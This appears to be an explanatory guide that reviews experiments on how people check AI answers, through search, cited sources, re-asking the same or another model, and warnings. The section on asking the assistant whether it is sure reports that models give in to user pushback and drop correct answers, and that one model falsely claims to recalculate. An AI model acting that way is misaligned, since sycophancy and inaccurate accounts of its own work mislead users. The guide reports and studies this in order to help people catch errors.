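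Searching more does not necessarily fix the problem. In a small study of 130 people, Leung and Urminsky prompted half of them to do a second search about caffeine. Their final beliefs were as closely related to their original ones as those of people who searched once. In another experiment, asking people to imagine the results of the opposite query before they searched roughly halved the gap between the "benefits" and "risks" groups, from 1.67 points to 0.87. A second search is probably more useful if the user words it to look for a different answer.

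On-screen advice may not be enough to make people search better. Elsweiler and colleagues asked 200 people to judge a misleading article and showed most of them one of four search tips. The tips were to use their own words, to read the article's first paragraph properly, to read all the results before writing a query, and to run several queries. None of the tips significantly improved the reliability of the sites in people's results, and 40% of participants ran only one query.

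The tip to read all the results seemed the most promising. In the group given that tip, 78% recognised the article as misleading, compared with 60% of those who got no tip. But each group had only about 40 people, and the researchers did not test whether this difference was larger than chance would produce. Of those given the tip to run several queries, 51% recognised the article as misleading, a lower share than with no tip.

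### A better query for one hard question

Yazan and colleagues' participants found it hardest to answer a question about when a country first recognized internet access as a basic human right. The researchers planted 2000 as the wrong answer, which is the year Estonia gave internet access a legal basis. They counted 2009, for France, as correct.

Suppose an assistant answers "Estonia, in 2000". These queries show how a user could check it:

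| Query | What it is likely to do |
|---|---|
| Estonia first country internet access human right 2000 | Repeats the answer, so it mostly finds pages that agree with it |
| first country to recognize internet access as a basic human right | Names no country or year, so other candidates can appear |
| Estonia 2000 internet access law wording | Helps to show whether Estonia created a human right or something narrower |
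| France 2009 internet access fundamental right decision | Looks for evidence about the rival answer |

The second query is the best place to start. The user should note every country and year on the results page, even if the first result names Estonia. Counting how many sites agree would probably give the wrong answer, because several repeat the Estonian claim.

The user next needs to find the condition that separates the candidates, which here is the phrase "basic human right". A law can entitle people to a service without calling it a human right, so the user needs to know how each country described its measure. The user searches for this wording with the last two queries, preferably in the law or decision itself or in a page that quotes it. According to Yazan and colleagues, Estonia's measure did not present internet access as a basic human right, while France officially recognised it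 as one in 2009.

The answer depends partly on the question's wording. Yazan and colleagues accept that Estonia would be correct if the question asked which country first *declared* the internet a human right. The distinction is fine, and some participants who chose 2000 may have understood the subject well. The multiple-choice format forced them to pick one year, whereas a person writing an article could mention both countries and explain the difference.

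The answers to other questions may depend on the date. Suriname had the most forest per person of any country during the experiment, but Guyana overtook it soon afterwards, according to updated sources. A user checking that claim should include the current year in the query and look at when each page was last updated.

This procedure combines advice from several experiments, and nobody has tested it as a whole. It is mainly meant to keep the user from stopping at the first source that agrees with the claim. It would be too much work for a pub quiz but could be worthwhile for a claim the user plans to publish.

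### How long searching takes

Most of the experiments recorded only the total time, which included reading instructions and filling in questionnaires.

| Experiment | Task | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and Hong | Judge one ChatGPT answer without search results | 39 seconds on average |
| Huang and Hong | Judge one ChatGPT answer beside ten search results | 82 seconds on average |
| Elsweiler and colleagues | Judge one news article after searching, with a questionnaire | 5 min 41 s (median) |
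| Nahar and colleagues | Judge nine AI answers, with a questionnaire; only one of three groups searched | 12 min 52 s (median) |
| Yazan and colleagues | Answer six hard questions with optional checking, a tutorial and a questionnaire | About 20 minutes on average |

Only Huang and Hong's figures allow a direct estimate of the extra time, which is about 43 seconds per answer. That is less than the one to three minutes assumed earlier for checking a restaurant's hours or a drug dose. But the search results were already on the page, so people did not have to think of a query, and they opened an average of only 20 links in the whole task. Even at that rate, checking all 30 answers would add more than 20 minutes, and in this study the checking did not help people catch the two errors.

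Searches may also become quicker because people read less. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) analysed a month of web browsing by 900 American adults. When Google showed an AI Overview, people clicked fewer links and were more likely to end their browsing session. The Overviews may not have caused all of this, since they may appear more often for questions that need only a short answer.

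A user who checks an AI answer with a search but reads only the AI overview on the results page has asked a second AI system and still hasn't looked at a source. In the experiment in *Can You Tell Me?* (2026), people who saw an AI overview had lower odds of answering correctly than people who saw ten plain links, but they were about equally confident. The effect presumably depends on whether the overview is right. Yazan and colleagues' search button opened Google's "web" tab, which leaves out the AI overview and is available to anyone.

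## Experiments on opening the assistant's own sources

Many AI answers contain links, which users can open with one click instead of having to word a search well. But a link can also make an answer look as if somebody has checked it, and users who find that reassuring have less reason to click. Experiments have found evidence of both effects.

### Sources compared with explanations

Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, first watched 16 people use ChatGPT in June 2024. Each person answered three questions, such as whether it is illegal to collect rainwater in Colorado, then repeated them with suggested follow-up prompts, such as a request for sources. In the first round, ChatGPT's initial answer was wrong 13 times, and people ended up agreeing with it nine of those times.

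Checking sources often helped. Over both rounds, people who checked the sources of a wrong answer rejected it seven times and accepted it four times. One person believed ChatGPT's answer to a puzzle about grains of rice on a Go board, then looked at the sources and realised that ChatGPT had used the wrong board size.

Sixteen people are too few to measure these effects, so Kim and colleagues ran a preregistered experiment with 308 American adults. Each person answered eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. The researchers chose questions that fewer than half of pilot participants had answered correctly. A fictional assistant called Theta answered each question, and half of its answers were wrong. Some answers came with a paragraph of explanation, some with three links, some with both and some with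 neither. The links led to real, relevant pages that were mostly accurate. People could open the links but could not run their own searches.

| What came with Theta's answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Average time per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% | 58 seconds |
| Explanation only | 78.2% | 82.8% | 64 seconds |
| Sources only | 73.4% | 68.2% | 79 seconds |
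| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 82 seconds |

Explanations made people more likely to accept Theta's answer whether it was right or wrong. Sources made them more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones. Without sources, people agreed with wrong answers more often than with right ones, because the researchers had picked questions that most people guess wrong.

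Sources alone were best for catching errors, but not necessarily best overall. If people behaved the same way with an assistant that was right 90% of the time, they would answer about 74% of questions correctly with both an explanation and sources, and 69% with sources alone. With both, they would accept slightly more errors but reject far fewer correct answers.

Explanations sometimes exposed an error, as three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is roughly half. People still agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when it was consistent. Comparing an answer with its own figures takes only a few seconds, so it is worth doing before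 opening any sources, but a consistent explanation is no evidence that the answer is true.

Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source link, while 45 opened at least one every time they had the chance. Participants opened a source for about a quarter of the answers that had any. They spent an average of 2.11 minutes on those questions, compared with 1.08 minutes when they didn't open any links.

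When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who had links but didn't open them and 19.5% for people who had no links. So people who clicked still got most of these questions wrong, even though the sources were good. The experiment recorded who clicked but not what they read, so it can't show whether they missed the relevant passage, misunderstood it or looked only at the top of the page.

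### Links that people do not open

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) tested whether citations increase trust even when they are irrelevant to the answer. They invited 303 people to ask a chatbot ten questions each and rate their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. GPT-4 generated the answers, which came with zero, one or five citations. Some participants got citations to pages that a Google search had found for the answer, while others got random pages found for other participants' questions.

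Average trust was 7.73 with no citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five was not statistically significant. After allowing for differences between participants, citations raised trust by 0.39 points and random citations lowered it by 0.27.

Ding and colleagues conclude that citations raise trust even when they are random. Their figures support this only weakly, because trust ratings were only about 0.13 points higher with random citations than with none. A rough calculation from the group sizes and the spread of the ratings suggests that a gap this small could easily be due to chance.

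A much larger experiment provides better evidence. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed AI search answers on subjects such as inflation and vaccines to a representative sample of 4,927 American adults. Adding reference links increased people's trust in the answers and their willingness to share them. Broken or invented links had about the same effect as valid ones.

The links in this experiment also led people to click more and spend longer on the answers, so the same link can reassure some people and prompt others to look further. People who trusted the AI answers more clicked more often but spent less time on the content, so a click is only weak evidence that somebody has checked a claim.

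Citations also seem to affect which answers people prefer. For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran a website where people typed in a request, saw answers from two unnamed AI models with web search, and could vote for the better one. They collected more than 12,000 votes between March and May 2025, and answers with more citations tended to win.

For about 800 of the conversations, the researchers used a language model to judge whether each cited page supported the claim attached to it. They then estimated how each kind of citation affected an answer's chance of winning. Having more supporting citations went with about the same increase in the odds as having more irrelevant ones (coefficients of 0.29 and 0.27). The number of citations that contradicted the claim had no clear effect.

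These are correlations, and voters may have preferred answers with many irrelevant links for other reasons. They also preferred longer answers, for example. Voting for an answer also doesn't mean believing every sentence in it. But if people had routinely opened the links and compared them with the text, answers with irrelevant citations should have received fewer votes.

A recent experiment suggests that seeing sources does not always raise trust. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 American adults a screenshot of a chatbot answer, sometimes with source icons underneath. The icons made little difference to how accurate people thought the answer was. Participants could not open the sources, and they were poor at spotting errors, rating right answers 3.78 out of 5 for accuracy on average and wrong ones 3.63. One wrong answer gave 500 mg twice daily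 as the starting dose of a blood pressure drug, when the right answer was 100 mg.

### Why people who check may be different

In Ding and colleagues' experiment, people trusted an answer less when they had checked its citations. The lower trust may have come first, because someone who already doubts an answer has more reason to look at its sources. The finding therefore doesn't establish that checking lowers trust by exposing bad answers.

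The checks were also superficial. Ding and colleagues counted a check whenever someone moved the mouse over a citation number, which displayed the page's web address. People did this for 193 of the 1,976 answers that had citations. An address can show that a page is about something else, but not whether the page supports the claim. Some of the checks may have been accidental. Of the people who saw five citations, 58% checked at least one, compared with 25% of those who saw only one, and a mouse is more likely to pass over a number by chance when there are five.

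People who discovered a random citation did not trust the chatbot's later answers any less. They may not have noticed the problem, or may have treated it as a single mistake.

Kim and colleagues' comparison of people who did and didn't open links has the same problem. Those who clicked may have been more patient, more interested in the question or better at judging evidence. They also did somewhat better when Theta was right (81.7% correct, compared with 74.8%). Some of them would probably have caught more errors even without opening a link, so the sources may not explain all of the 13-point gap on wrong answers.

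The comparison between answers with and without links doesn't have this problem, because the researchers decided at random which answers had them. Supplying links to good pages therefore reduced agreement with wrong answers. To measure the effect of opening the links, researchers would have to choose at random who opens them. The benefit might be smaller for people who wouldn't have clicked by choice, since they may read the page less carefully.

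### Showing people the right passage

Several experiments from 2026 varied how sources appear. In *Seeing to Think?*, He and Liu (2026) asked 372 people to write a short essay on a policy question, such as universal health care, with the help of an AI assistant. Each person saw the sources in one of four ways: in a list behind a button, in a list below the answer, on cards that appeared when the mouse passed over a citation, or in a sidebar beside the text. Every design showed the source's title, website and a short extract.

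People opened few sources in any of the designs. Those with the hover cards cited sources about five times in their essays but opened a source only about once on average, perhaps because the extract seemed to be enough. When the list was behind a button, people opened sources between four and five times. People with the sidebar wrote better-argued essays when the assistant gave many citations, but worse-argued ones when it gave few. None of the designs clearly changed how much people trusted the assistant, and the researchers did not test whether people caught errors.

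*Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026) also found that users glanced at references more often than they opened them. In the study, 12 students judged the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems. Even with ChatGPT, where they used references most, they hovered over about 22% of the references and clicked on about 12%.

An extract from the source can be enough to check an AI's answer if it contains the right passage. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested this with three articles about threatened animals. An AI system had extracted details from each article, such as where a study took place and what it found, and the researchers replaced about 30% of these with plausible errors. Participants judged whether each detail was correct. One group had the full article, another had the three paragraphs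 that best matched the AI's answer, and a third had an explanation written by a language model.

People given the three paragraphs were faster than those given the full article, and about as accurate. People given the AI explanation were also fast, but they accepted more of the AI's answers and missed more errors. This fits Kim and colleagues' finding that explanations make wrong answers more convincing.

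For complicated answers, the full article may still be better than three matching paragraphs. One planted error was a list of actions that an article supposedly recommended, including limits on hunting permits. The matching paragraphs could show some of what the article did recommend, but a reader would need the rest of the article to be sure that it never mentioned permits.

Law, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*, found a similar result for claims about website statistics. When people hovered over a number, a panel showed how the system had calculated it. In one experiment, which used only correct claims, people rated the claims as more accurate with these panels than with no explanation. In another, people rated wrong claims as less accurate with the panels than with program code or no explanation. The panels gave people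 the evidence for a particular number without requiring them to understand code.

The experiments suggest that a citation helps users catch an error when it leads to a relevant page and they open it and read the part that bears on the claim. Kim and colleagues supplied relevant pages, and people who opened them did better, although many may not have found the right part. Irons and colleagues' study gave people extracts, so they did not have to search for that part. Most people in the trust and preference studies probably never read a source, so a bad citation could be as persuasive as a good one.

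### How to do a support check

One article in Irons and colleagues' study was about the capercaillie, a large grouse threatened in Scotland. Conservationists had tried leaving out carrion so that predators would eat fewer eggs and chicks. Suppose an assistant cites the article and states that this raised breeding success by 35% and cut predator sightings by 70%. A user could check the claim as follows.

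1. Pick out the parts of the sentence that could be wrong. Here they are the method, the 35% rise and the 70% drop.
2. Open the link beside that sentence, and make sure it leads to the page the assistant named. If the link is broken, search for the title.
3. Search within the page for the most distinctive detail. Try "35%", then "35 per cent", then a word such as "breeding".
4. Read the whole paragraph around any match. Note the date and, for research, what the researchers measured and in whom or what.
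5. Compare each part of the claim with the page, including words such as "caused" or "always" that make it stronger.
6. Decide whether the page supports the claim, supports only part of it, contradicts it or doesn't mention it.

Neither figure is in the article. It reports that the share of nests lost to predators fell from 53% to 22% and that the number of chicks per hen rose by 130%. The assistant was right that the feeding helped but wrong about both results. A user who stopped after reading that the feeding worked would have missed both errors.

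When the page doesn't mention the claim, the next step is an independent search. If the user can't find support anywhere and the claim matters, they should leave it out.

Some assistants quote the sentence they rely on. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight people, who liked such extracts because they made checking easier. But the quotations can be unreliable. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) tested whether AI models could back their medical claims with word-for-word quotations, and the best systems fully supported about 75% of the claims. For the rest, the quotation could be missing, inaccurate or too weak for the claim.

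How long a check takes depends mostly on step 4. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, opening sources was associated with about one extra minute per question. Checking a general statement, such as what a report recommends, takes longer because there may be no single phrase to search for. The user should at least read the summary and the conclusion.

### When to check the source as well

A support check shows whether the assistant reported its source accurately, but not whether the source is right. For example, an assistant might state that a higher minimum wage will cost many jobs and link to an article on minimumwage.com, the lobbying firm's site from Wineburg and McGrew's study. The article may well support the claim, which would then pass every step above. The user would have to read laterally to find out who is behind the site.

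This lateral reading usually makes most sense after the support check. Searching a page for a phrase takes seconds, and if the claim isn't there, it hardly matters who published the page. If it is there, the user should look up any publisher they don't already know, unless they have good reason to trust it on the point in question, such as a national statistics office on the size of a population.

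Lateral reading is especially important when an answer relies on blogs or social media, where anyone can publish. Voters in Search Arena tended to prefer answers that cited social media and community platforms such as Substack, and to like answers less if they cited Wikipedia. Miroyan and colleagues suggest that Wikipedia articles may have been too broad or out of date for some questions, so these votes don't necessarily show poor judgment. But the votes give companies that build assistants little reason to avoid sources that need more checking.

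A cited page may also be repeating somebody else's claim. The capercaillie article was a report for general readers, so anyone planning to publish the 130% figure should find the original study and repeat the support check there. If several of the assistant's links lead back to the same study, they count as one source.

None of these experiments tested what happens when an assistant repeats a misleading page. Kim and colleagues gave people mostly accurate sources, and Irons and colleagues required participants to treat the article as correct. If the page is misleading, opening the link could make people more confident in the error, as unreliable search results seem to do.

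## Experiments on asking again or asking another AI

Opening a source takes a minute or more. It is quicker to ask the assistant whether it is sure, repeat the question in a new chat, or ask a different AI system. An assistant that changes its answer when challenged may only be giving way to the user, but if two separate answers contradict each other, at least one is wrong.

### Asking the assistant whether it is sure

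*Are You Sure?* (2023) describes an early test of asking again. A simulated user challenged each model's answer with lines such as "Are you sure?" or "My teacher told me this answer is wrong." Models often changed their answers, and their accuracy tended to fall.

In *Certainty robustness*, Saadat and Nemzer (2026) ran a similar test on newer models, using 200 maths and reasoning questions. The models had no web search or other tools. After each answer, the researchers replied "Are you sure?" in one copy of the conversation and "You are wrong!" in another.

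| Model | Right at first (of 200) | "Are you sure?": right to wrong | "Are you sure?": wrong to right | "You are wrong!": right to wrong | "You are wrong!": wrong to right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 72 | 6 | 30 | 11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 9 | 10 | 93 | 11 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 2 | 7 | 14 | 11 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 73 | 6 | 12 | 14 | 18 |

A user who always asked GPT-5.2 "Are you sure?" and took the second answer would have had 67 right answers instead of 133. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept most of its right answers when asked that question but changed most of them when told it was wrong. Gemini 3 Pro kept nearly all of its right answers in both cases.

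None of the models was good at finding its own errors. When asked "Are you sure?", Gemini corrected seven of its 31 wrong answers (23%), and the other models corrected between 9% and 14% of theirs. So when an assistant sticks to its answer, the user learns little about whether the answer is right. A changed answer is also hard to interpret. Seven of Gemini's nine changes between a right and a wrong answer were corrections, compared with only six of GPT-5.2's 78.

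*No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports a similar imbalance. When challenged, the two small models it tested dropped 42% to 43% of their right answers but corrected only about 13% of their wrong ones.

A model may also change its answer simply because it has to answer twice. To account for this, Huang and Zhang (2026) replayed each conversation with and without the user's challenge. Their paper, *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested eleven leading models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, for sycophancy, the tendency to go along with the user at the expense of accuracy.

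On 240 short moral scenarios, the models' reactions depended heavily on the user's wording. GPT-5 mini changed its verdict 38 percentage points more often when the user stated the opposite opinion, but only five points more often when the user expressed doubt without taking a side. For Claude Haiku 4.5, doubt had the larger effect, at 22 points compared with 13 for the opposite opinion. Opus 5 hardly changed its verdicts. Claude Sonnet 5 had called pouring water on an open wound to clean it acceptable in all 21 trial answers, but it switched to "wrong" when the user disagreed.

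Huang and Zhang also gave six of the models arithmetic problems, where a changed answer could be right or wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often redid the calculation when challenged. Under the four polite challenges that most often prompted this, 85% to 94% of the recalculated replies reached the correct conclusion. Haiku 4.5 usually gave in without showing working, and when the user stated the opposite opinion, it abandoned right answers more readily than wrong ones. In one reply it said it was recalculating, showed no working and gave a new wrong value. Users should therefore look for fresh working in the reply, because an apology and a new number don't show that the new answer is correct.

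The newest models may be less likely to change their answers under pushback, but the evidence is mixed. In a small set of tests in *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), Sonnet 4.6 never retracted an answer under pushback, and Haiku 4.5 did so only 3.3% of the time. Yet on Huang and Zhang's arithmetic problems, an opposing opinion changed Haiku's answers about 70 points more often. A model's resistance to pushback may therefore depend on the kind of question.

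*FIGS* (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, in simulated conversations. An instruction to put accuracy first cut the share of sycophantic failures from 27% to 3% for Astra and from 64% to 7% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, but it also made most of the models colder towards users. People could add a similar line to an assistant's custom instructions, which might make it less likely to give way to the user but would not supply evidence about whether a claim is true.

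The main weakness of asking "Are you sure?" to check factual claims is that a model can't work out what a paper found without the paper, though it can redo a sum from the numbers in the question. Illingworth's request for the exact supporting sentence is a better follow-up.

### Asking the same question afresh

Huang and Zhang found that when a conversation already contained an answer, models repeated it more often than their separate attempts at the question would predict. Asking again in a new chat, preferably with the assistant's memory of past chats switched off, removes the first answer's influence and is therefore a stronger test than asking again in the same chat.

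Asking again works because a language model chooses each word partly at random from the likely candidates. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) illustrates this with two unfinished sentences. After "Lionel Messi is a", the word "footballer" is so probable that almost every attempt produces it. After "John Smith is a", many professions are about equally likely, so the attempts differ. Similarly, a model with no information about the results of a poetry study might write 27% in one chat and 15% or 40% in the next.

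SelfCheckGPT turns this into a score. The researchers had GPT-3 write 238 Wikipedia-style passages, mostly about people, and then generated 20 more versions of each. In the most accurate form of the method, another model decided whether each version supported each sentence of the original passage. The score for a sentence is

S = (x₁ + x₂ + … + x_N) / N

where N is the number of extra versions, and each x is 0 if that version supports the sentence and 1 if it doesn't. (Unclear cases count as 0.5.) If three of 20 versions support a sentence, its score is 17/20, or 0.85, which suggests an invention. If 19 support it, the score is 0.05.

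Human raters found errors in 73% of the 1,908 sentences. The method's average precision at finding those sentences was 93%, compared with 73% for guessing. (Average precision is the share of flagged sentences that are wrong, averaged over looser and stricter cut-offs.) Finding serious errors in passages that were not entirely made up was harder, with an average precision of 53%, compared with 30% for guessing. Users of current assistants face something closer to this second task, because most sentences around an error are now true.

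Four extra versions were nearly as useful as 20. The correlation between the method's scores for whole passages and the human ratings was 0.76 with four versions and 0.78 with 20. It rose to 0.86 when the researchers instead compared the passages with just the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article.

The models have changed a great deal since then, but researchers still use the method as a point of comparison, as in *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026). Huang and Zhang's results also suggest that varying answers signal uncertainty in current models. When a model's repeated answers to a scenario had varied widely, an opposing opinion changed its verdict about 40 points more often than when they had all agreed.

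Consistent answers can still be wrong, because a model that learned an incorrect date from its training text may give that date every time. Answers can also differ without being wrong, since one summary may leave out a true detail that another includes. A contradiction, such as two different dates for the same event, is a better warning sign.

### What people do with several answers

Comparing answers by hand is tedious. For *RELIC* (2023), Cheng, Sachan and colleagues first watched five people answer questions using repeated GPT-3 outputs. Nobody generated more than five answers to a question, and one person said comparing more than three was too much.

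The researchers then built an interface, RELIC, that compares an answer with 20 others and marks how many support or contradict each claim. Ten people used it to correct a biography of Don Featherstone, the creator of the pink plastic flamingo. When the answers conflicted on a detail, some people kept only what the answers agreed on. They changed his birthplace from "Leominster, Massachusetts" to "Massachusetts", and the year he entered a hall of fame from 2007 to "2000s". But one participant kept the phrase "after much trial and error" because it made sense, even though none of the other answers supported it.

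People found RELIC easy to use, but the study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the tool made them more accurate. All ten participants said they would never ask an ordinary chatbot the same question several times to compare the answers, so this check is unlikely to become a habit unless it involves very few answers or software does the comparing.

*One vs. Many* (Lee, Son and colleagues, 2024) tested smaller numbers of answers with 252 people in Britain and the United States. Participants first answered which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science, then read one, two or three AI-written passages. Some passages gave the correct answer, the United Kingdom, and others gave Germany. Participants could not search for more information.

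People who read conflicting passages rated the AI as less capable. Conflict also improved their scores on questions about the content, after adjusting for how many of the passages were correct and which came first. This benefit was clear for people who read two passages but not for those who read three. Several people said the differences made them stop and read more carefully.

Agreement was very persuasive, even when the AI was wrong. Fifty-seven people started with a different answer from the AI's and then saw either a single passage or passages that all agreed. Of these, 54 switched to the AI's answer, including 18 of the 19 who had started with the right answer. When three passages split two to one, only 38 of 54 people switched to the majority answer. Some people may have been reporting the passages' answer instead of what they believed, since the final question was part of a reading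 test.

Two fresh answers are probably enough for most purposes. If they conflict, the user should open a source rather than ask for a third answer, because they may be tempted to go with the majority. One of Lee and colleagues' participants, for example, felt confident about Germany because it "came out twice out of the three passages".

### Asking a different AI system

Some people already check what they read by asking a chatbot. The *Codebook for the Evaluation of Online Information by Adolescents*, which classifies students' reasons for believing online posts, lists "I asked ChatGPT" as a form of lateral reading. Whether this helps depends on how accurate the chatbot is and what people do when it is wrong.

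*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) compared AI explanations with Wikipedia passages as aids for checking claims. The researchers asked 80 online workers to judge 20 claims each, such as the claim that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons. Half of the claims were true. Some people saw only the claim, some also saw ten Wikipedia paragraphs, and some also saw an explanation that ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) had written from those paragraphs.

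| | Claim only | Wikipedia passages | ChatGPT explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments overall | 59% | 73% | 74% |
| When ChatGPT was right | 61% | 79% | 87% |
| When ChatGPT was wrong | 49% | 54% | 35% |
| Average time per claim | Not compared | 2.5 minutes | 1 minute |

ChatGPT's explanations saved people a minute and a half per claim without lowering their overall accuracy. But when ChatGPT was wrong, they did worse than people who had no help. They spent about as long on its wrong explanations as on its right ones, so they don't seem to have noticed the errors.

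Si and colleagues tested two ways to reduce overreliance on ChatGPT. One showed people ChatGPT's arguments for and against each claim, and the other showed its explanation together with the passages. Both reduced overreliance, but neither made people significantly more accurate than the passages alone did.

GPT-3.5 gave the right verdict on 78% of these claims, and current models would do much better. If people behaved the same way with an AI that was right 95% of the time, they would judge about 84% of claims correctly with its explanations and 78% with the passages. However, someone looking for fabrications needs the second AI to be right about the claims the first one got wrong. These are likely to be harder than average, so a model's general accuracy overstates how much it will help.

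The second AI also needs good evidence. Without the Wikipedia paragraphs, GPT-3.5's accuracy on the claims fell from 78% to 59.5%. A user who has the cited paper can paste in the relevant pages, ask about their contents, and then find the supporting passage in the paper to confirm the answer.

In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023) showed 2,159 Americans 40 real political headlines, half of them true. They asked some participants whether they believed each headline and others whether they would share it. Some saw a fact-check by GPT-3.5 under each headline, and others saw one written by humans.

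GPT-3.5 labeled 18 of the 20 false headlines false. It labeled only three of the 20 true headlines true, four false and 13 uncertain. The human fact-checks widened the gap between belief in true and false headlines by 18 percentage points, while the AI ones made no significant difference. When the AI labeled a true headline false, belief in it fell by 13 points. When it labeled a false headline uncertain, belief rose by nine points, although there were only two such headlines.

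An assistant that can search the web would probably confirm more of the true headlines. An "unsure" verdict may still matter, because some people seem to take it as mild support. Treating it as a reason to search for the claim is safer.

One group could choose whether to see the AI's fact-checks. About half opened nearly all of them, and the rest opened few. They were no more likely to open one for a false headline than for a true one. Yazan and colleagues found a similar split. In their study, people who consulted more AI sources were clearly more accurate only when the first chatbot was right.

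### How often two systems make the same mistake

A second check adds most when it catches errors that the first one misses. Suppose each of two checks catches 70% of errors. Out of 100 errors, the first check catches 70 and leaves 30. If the checks are independent, the second catches 70% of those 30, or 21, so together they catch 91. If both checks miss the same errors, the second catches none of the 30 and the total stays at 70. In general,

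share of errors caught = 1 − 0.3 × m

where m is the chance that the second check misses an error the first has missed. For independent checks m is 0.3, and for identical ones it is 1. If m is 0.6, the two checks together catch 82% of errors.

Different AI systems often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. In another set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, so a second assistant from a different company is the better choice. But more accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies.

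These figures cover only questions that both models got wrong, so they don't give the value of m. The next table shows why that matters. It assumes that each of two assistants is wrong 10% of the time and that, when both are wrong, they give the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The last column also assumes, only for illustration, that the second assistant is wrong on half of the questions the first gets wrong.

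| | Independent errors | Partly shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both are right | 81% | 85% |
| Both give the same wrong answer | 0.6% | 3% |
| They disagree | 18.4% | 12% |
| Chance of an error when they agree | 0.7% | 3.4% |
| Chance that the first answer is wrong when they disagree | 51% | 58% |

When two systems share some of their errors, agreement between them still cuts the chance of an error from 10% to 3.4%, but it is much less reassuring than agreement between independent systems. Disagreement is a strong warning in both columns. A second AI is therefore more useful for finding answers that need a source check than for confirming that answers are correct.

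Asking many AI systems and following the majority doesn't eliminate errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested this with 15 models on multiple-choice legal questions. The majority answer was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but it was often outvoted. When models failed on a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

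Multiple-choice tests probably exaggerate how often systems repeat each other's fabrications, because they offer only a few wrong answers. An invented percentage could be almost any number, so a second assistant asked what the poetry paper measured would be unlikely to answer 27% unless the user put that figure in the question.

Different models are more likely to share an error when it is a popular misconception, since they learn from much of the same online text. *TruthfulQA* (2021), which introduced the questions that Nahar and colleagues later used, found that the best model of the time answered 58% of them truthfully, compared with 94% for humans. The model's false answers often resembled common misconceptions. Newer models do better, but asking a second AI is still a poor way to check a belief that many websites repeat. Two systems can also make the same error because the user leaves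 a condition, such as kidney disease, out of both questions.

One misleading web page can also affect several assistants if they all find it. *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar situation, except that three copies of a model debated questions before settling on an answer, which separate assistants don't do. In one test with moral questions, the copies were right about 88% of the time without added information, 72% when one copy received a false statement, and 55% when all three did. Users can often spot a shared source by checking whether the two answers link to the same page.

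## Experiments that build checking into the interface

Few people will compare several AI answers by hand. Designers can save users some of that effort by putting a warning, a mark or a button next to the answer. More demanding designs hold back the answer until the user has done some thinking. Most experiments on these designs used AI answers, so their results apply more directly than those of the classroom trials. But many measured whether people accepted wrong answers, and some didn't let people check anything.

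### General warnings

The simplest design is a standing notice that the assistant can be wrong. Nahar, Seo and colleagues tested one with 419 American adults in *Fakes of Varying Shades* (2024). Participants rated true answers, answers with minor errors and answers with major errors, as in the later search experiment by Nahar, Lee and colleagues. One minor error was that the sun looks pale violet from space, and the matching major error was that it looks neon green. Some participants saw a line under every answer warning of inaccurate information about people, places or facts, based on ChatGPT's notice at the time.

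| | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy rating of true answers (out of 5) | 3.98 | 4.00 |
| Average rating of minor errors | 3.29 | 3.13 |
| Average rating of major errors | 2.56 | 2.30 |
| Minor errors people recognised | 25% | 32% |
| Major errors people recognised | 48% | 57% |

The warning made people better at telling true answers from wrong ones without making them doubt the true ones. But the effect was small, and people still missed about two-thirds of the minor errors. With the warning, they pressed "dislike" on more of the wrong answers but were just as willing to like and share them as they were without it.

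Searching seems to help more than a warning. The warning widened the gap between the ratings of true answers and answers with minor errors by about 0.18 points, while people's own Google searches in the later experiment widened it by 0.42. The comparison is rough because different AI models wrote the answers. A warning, however, takes only a few seconds to read.

The warning may have less effect in daily life than in Nahar and colleagues' experiment, where two-thirds of the answers were wrong and participants had to rate the accuracy of each one. In a randomised trial by Kıyak and colleagues, medical students used ChatGPT to help them make diagnoses. Unlike Nahar's participants, they were trying to complete a task, as most users are. The standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how much they followed its advice. Blanchard and colleagues, whose review includes this trial,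 conclude that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects of the approaches they reviewed.

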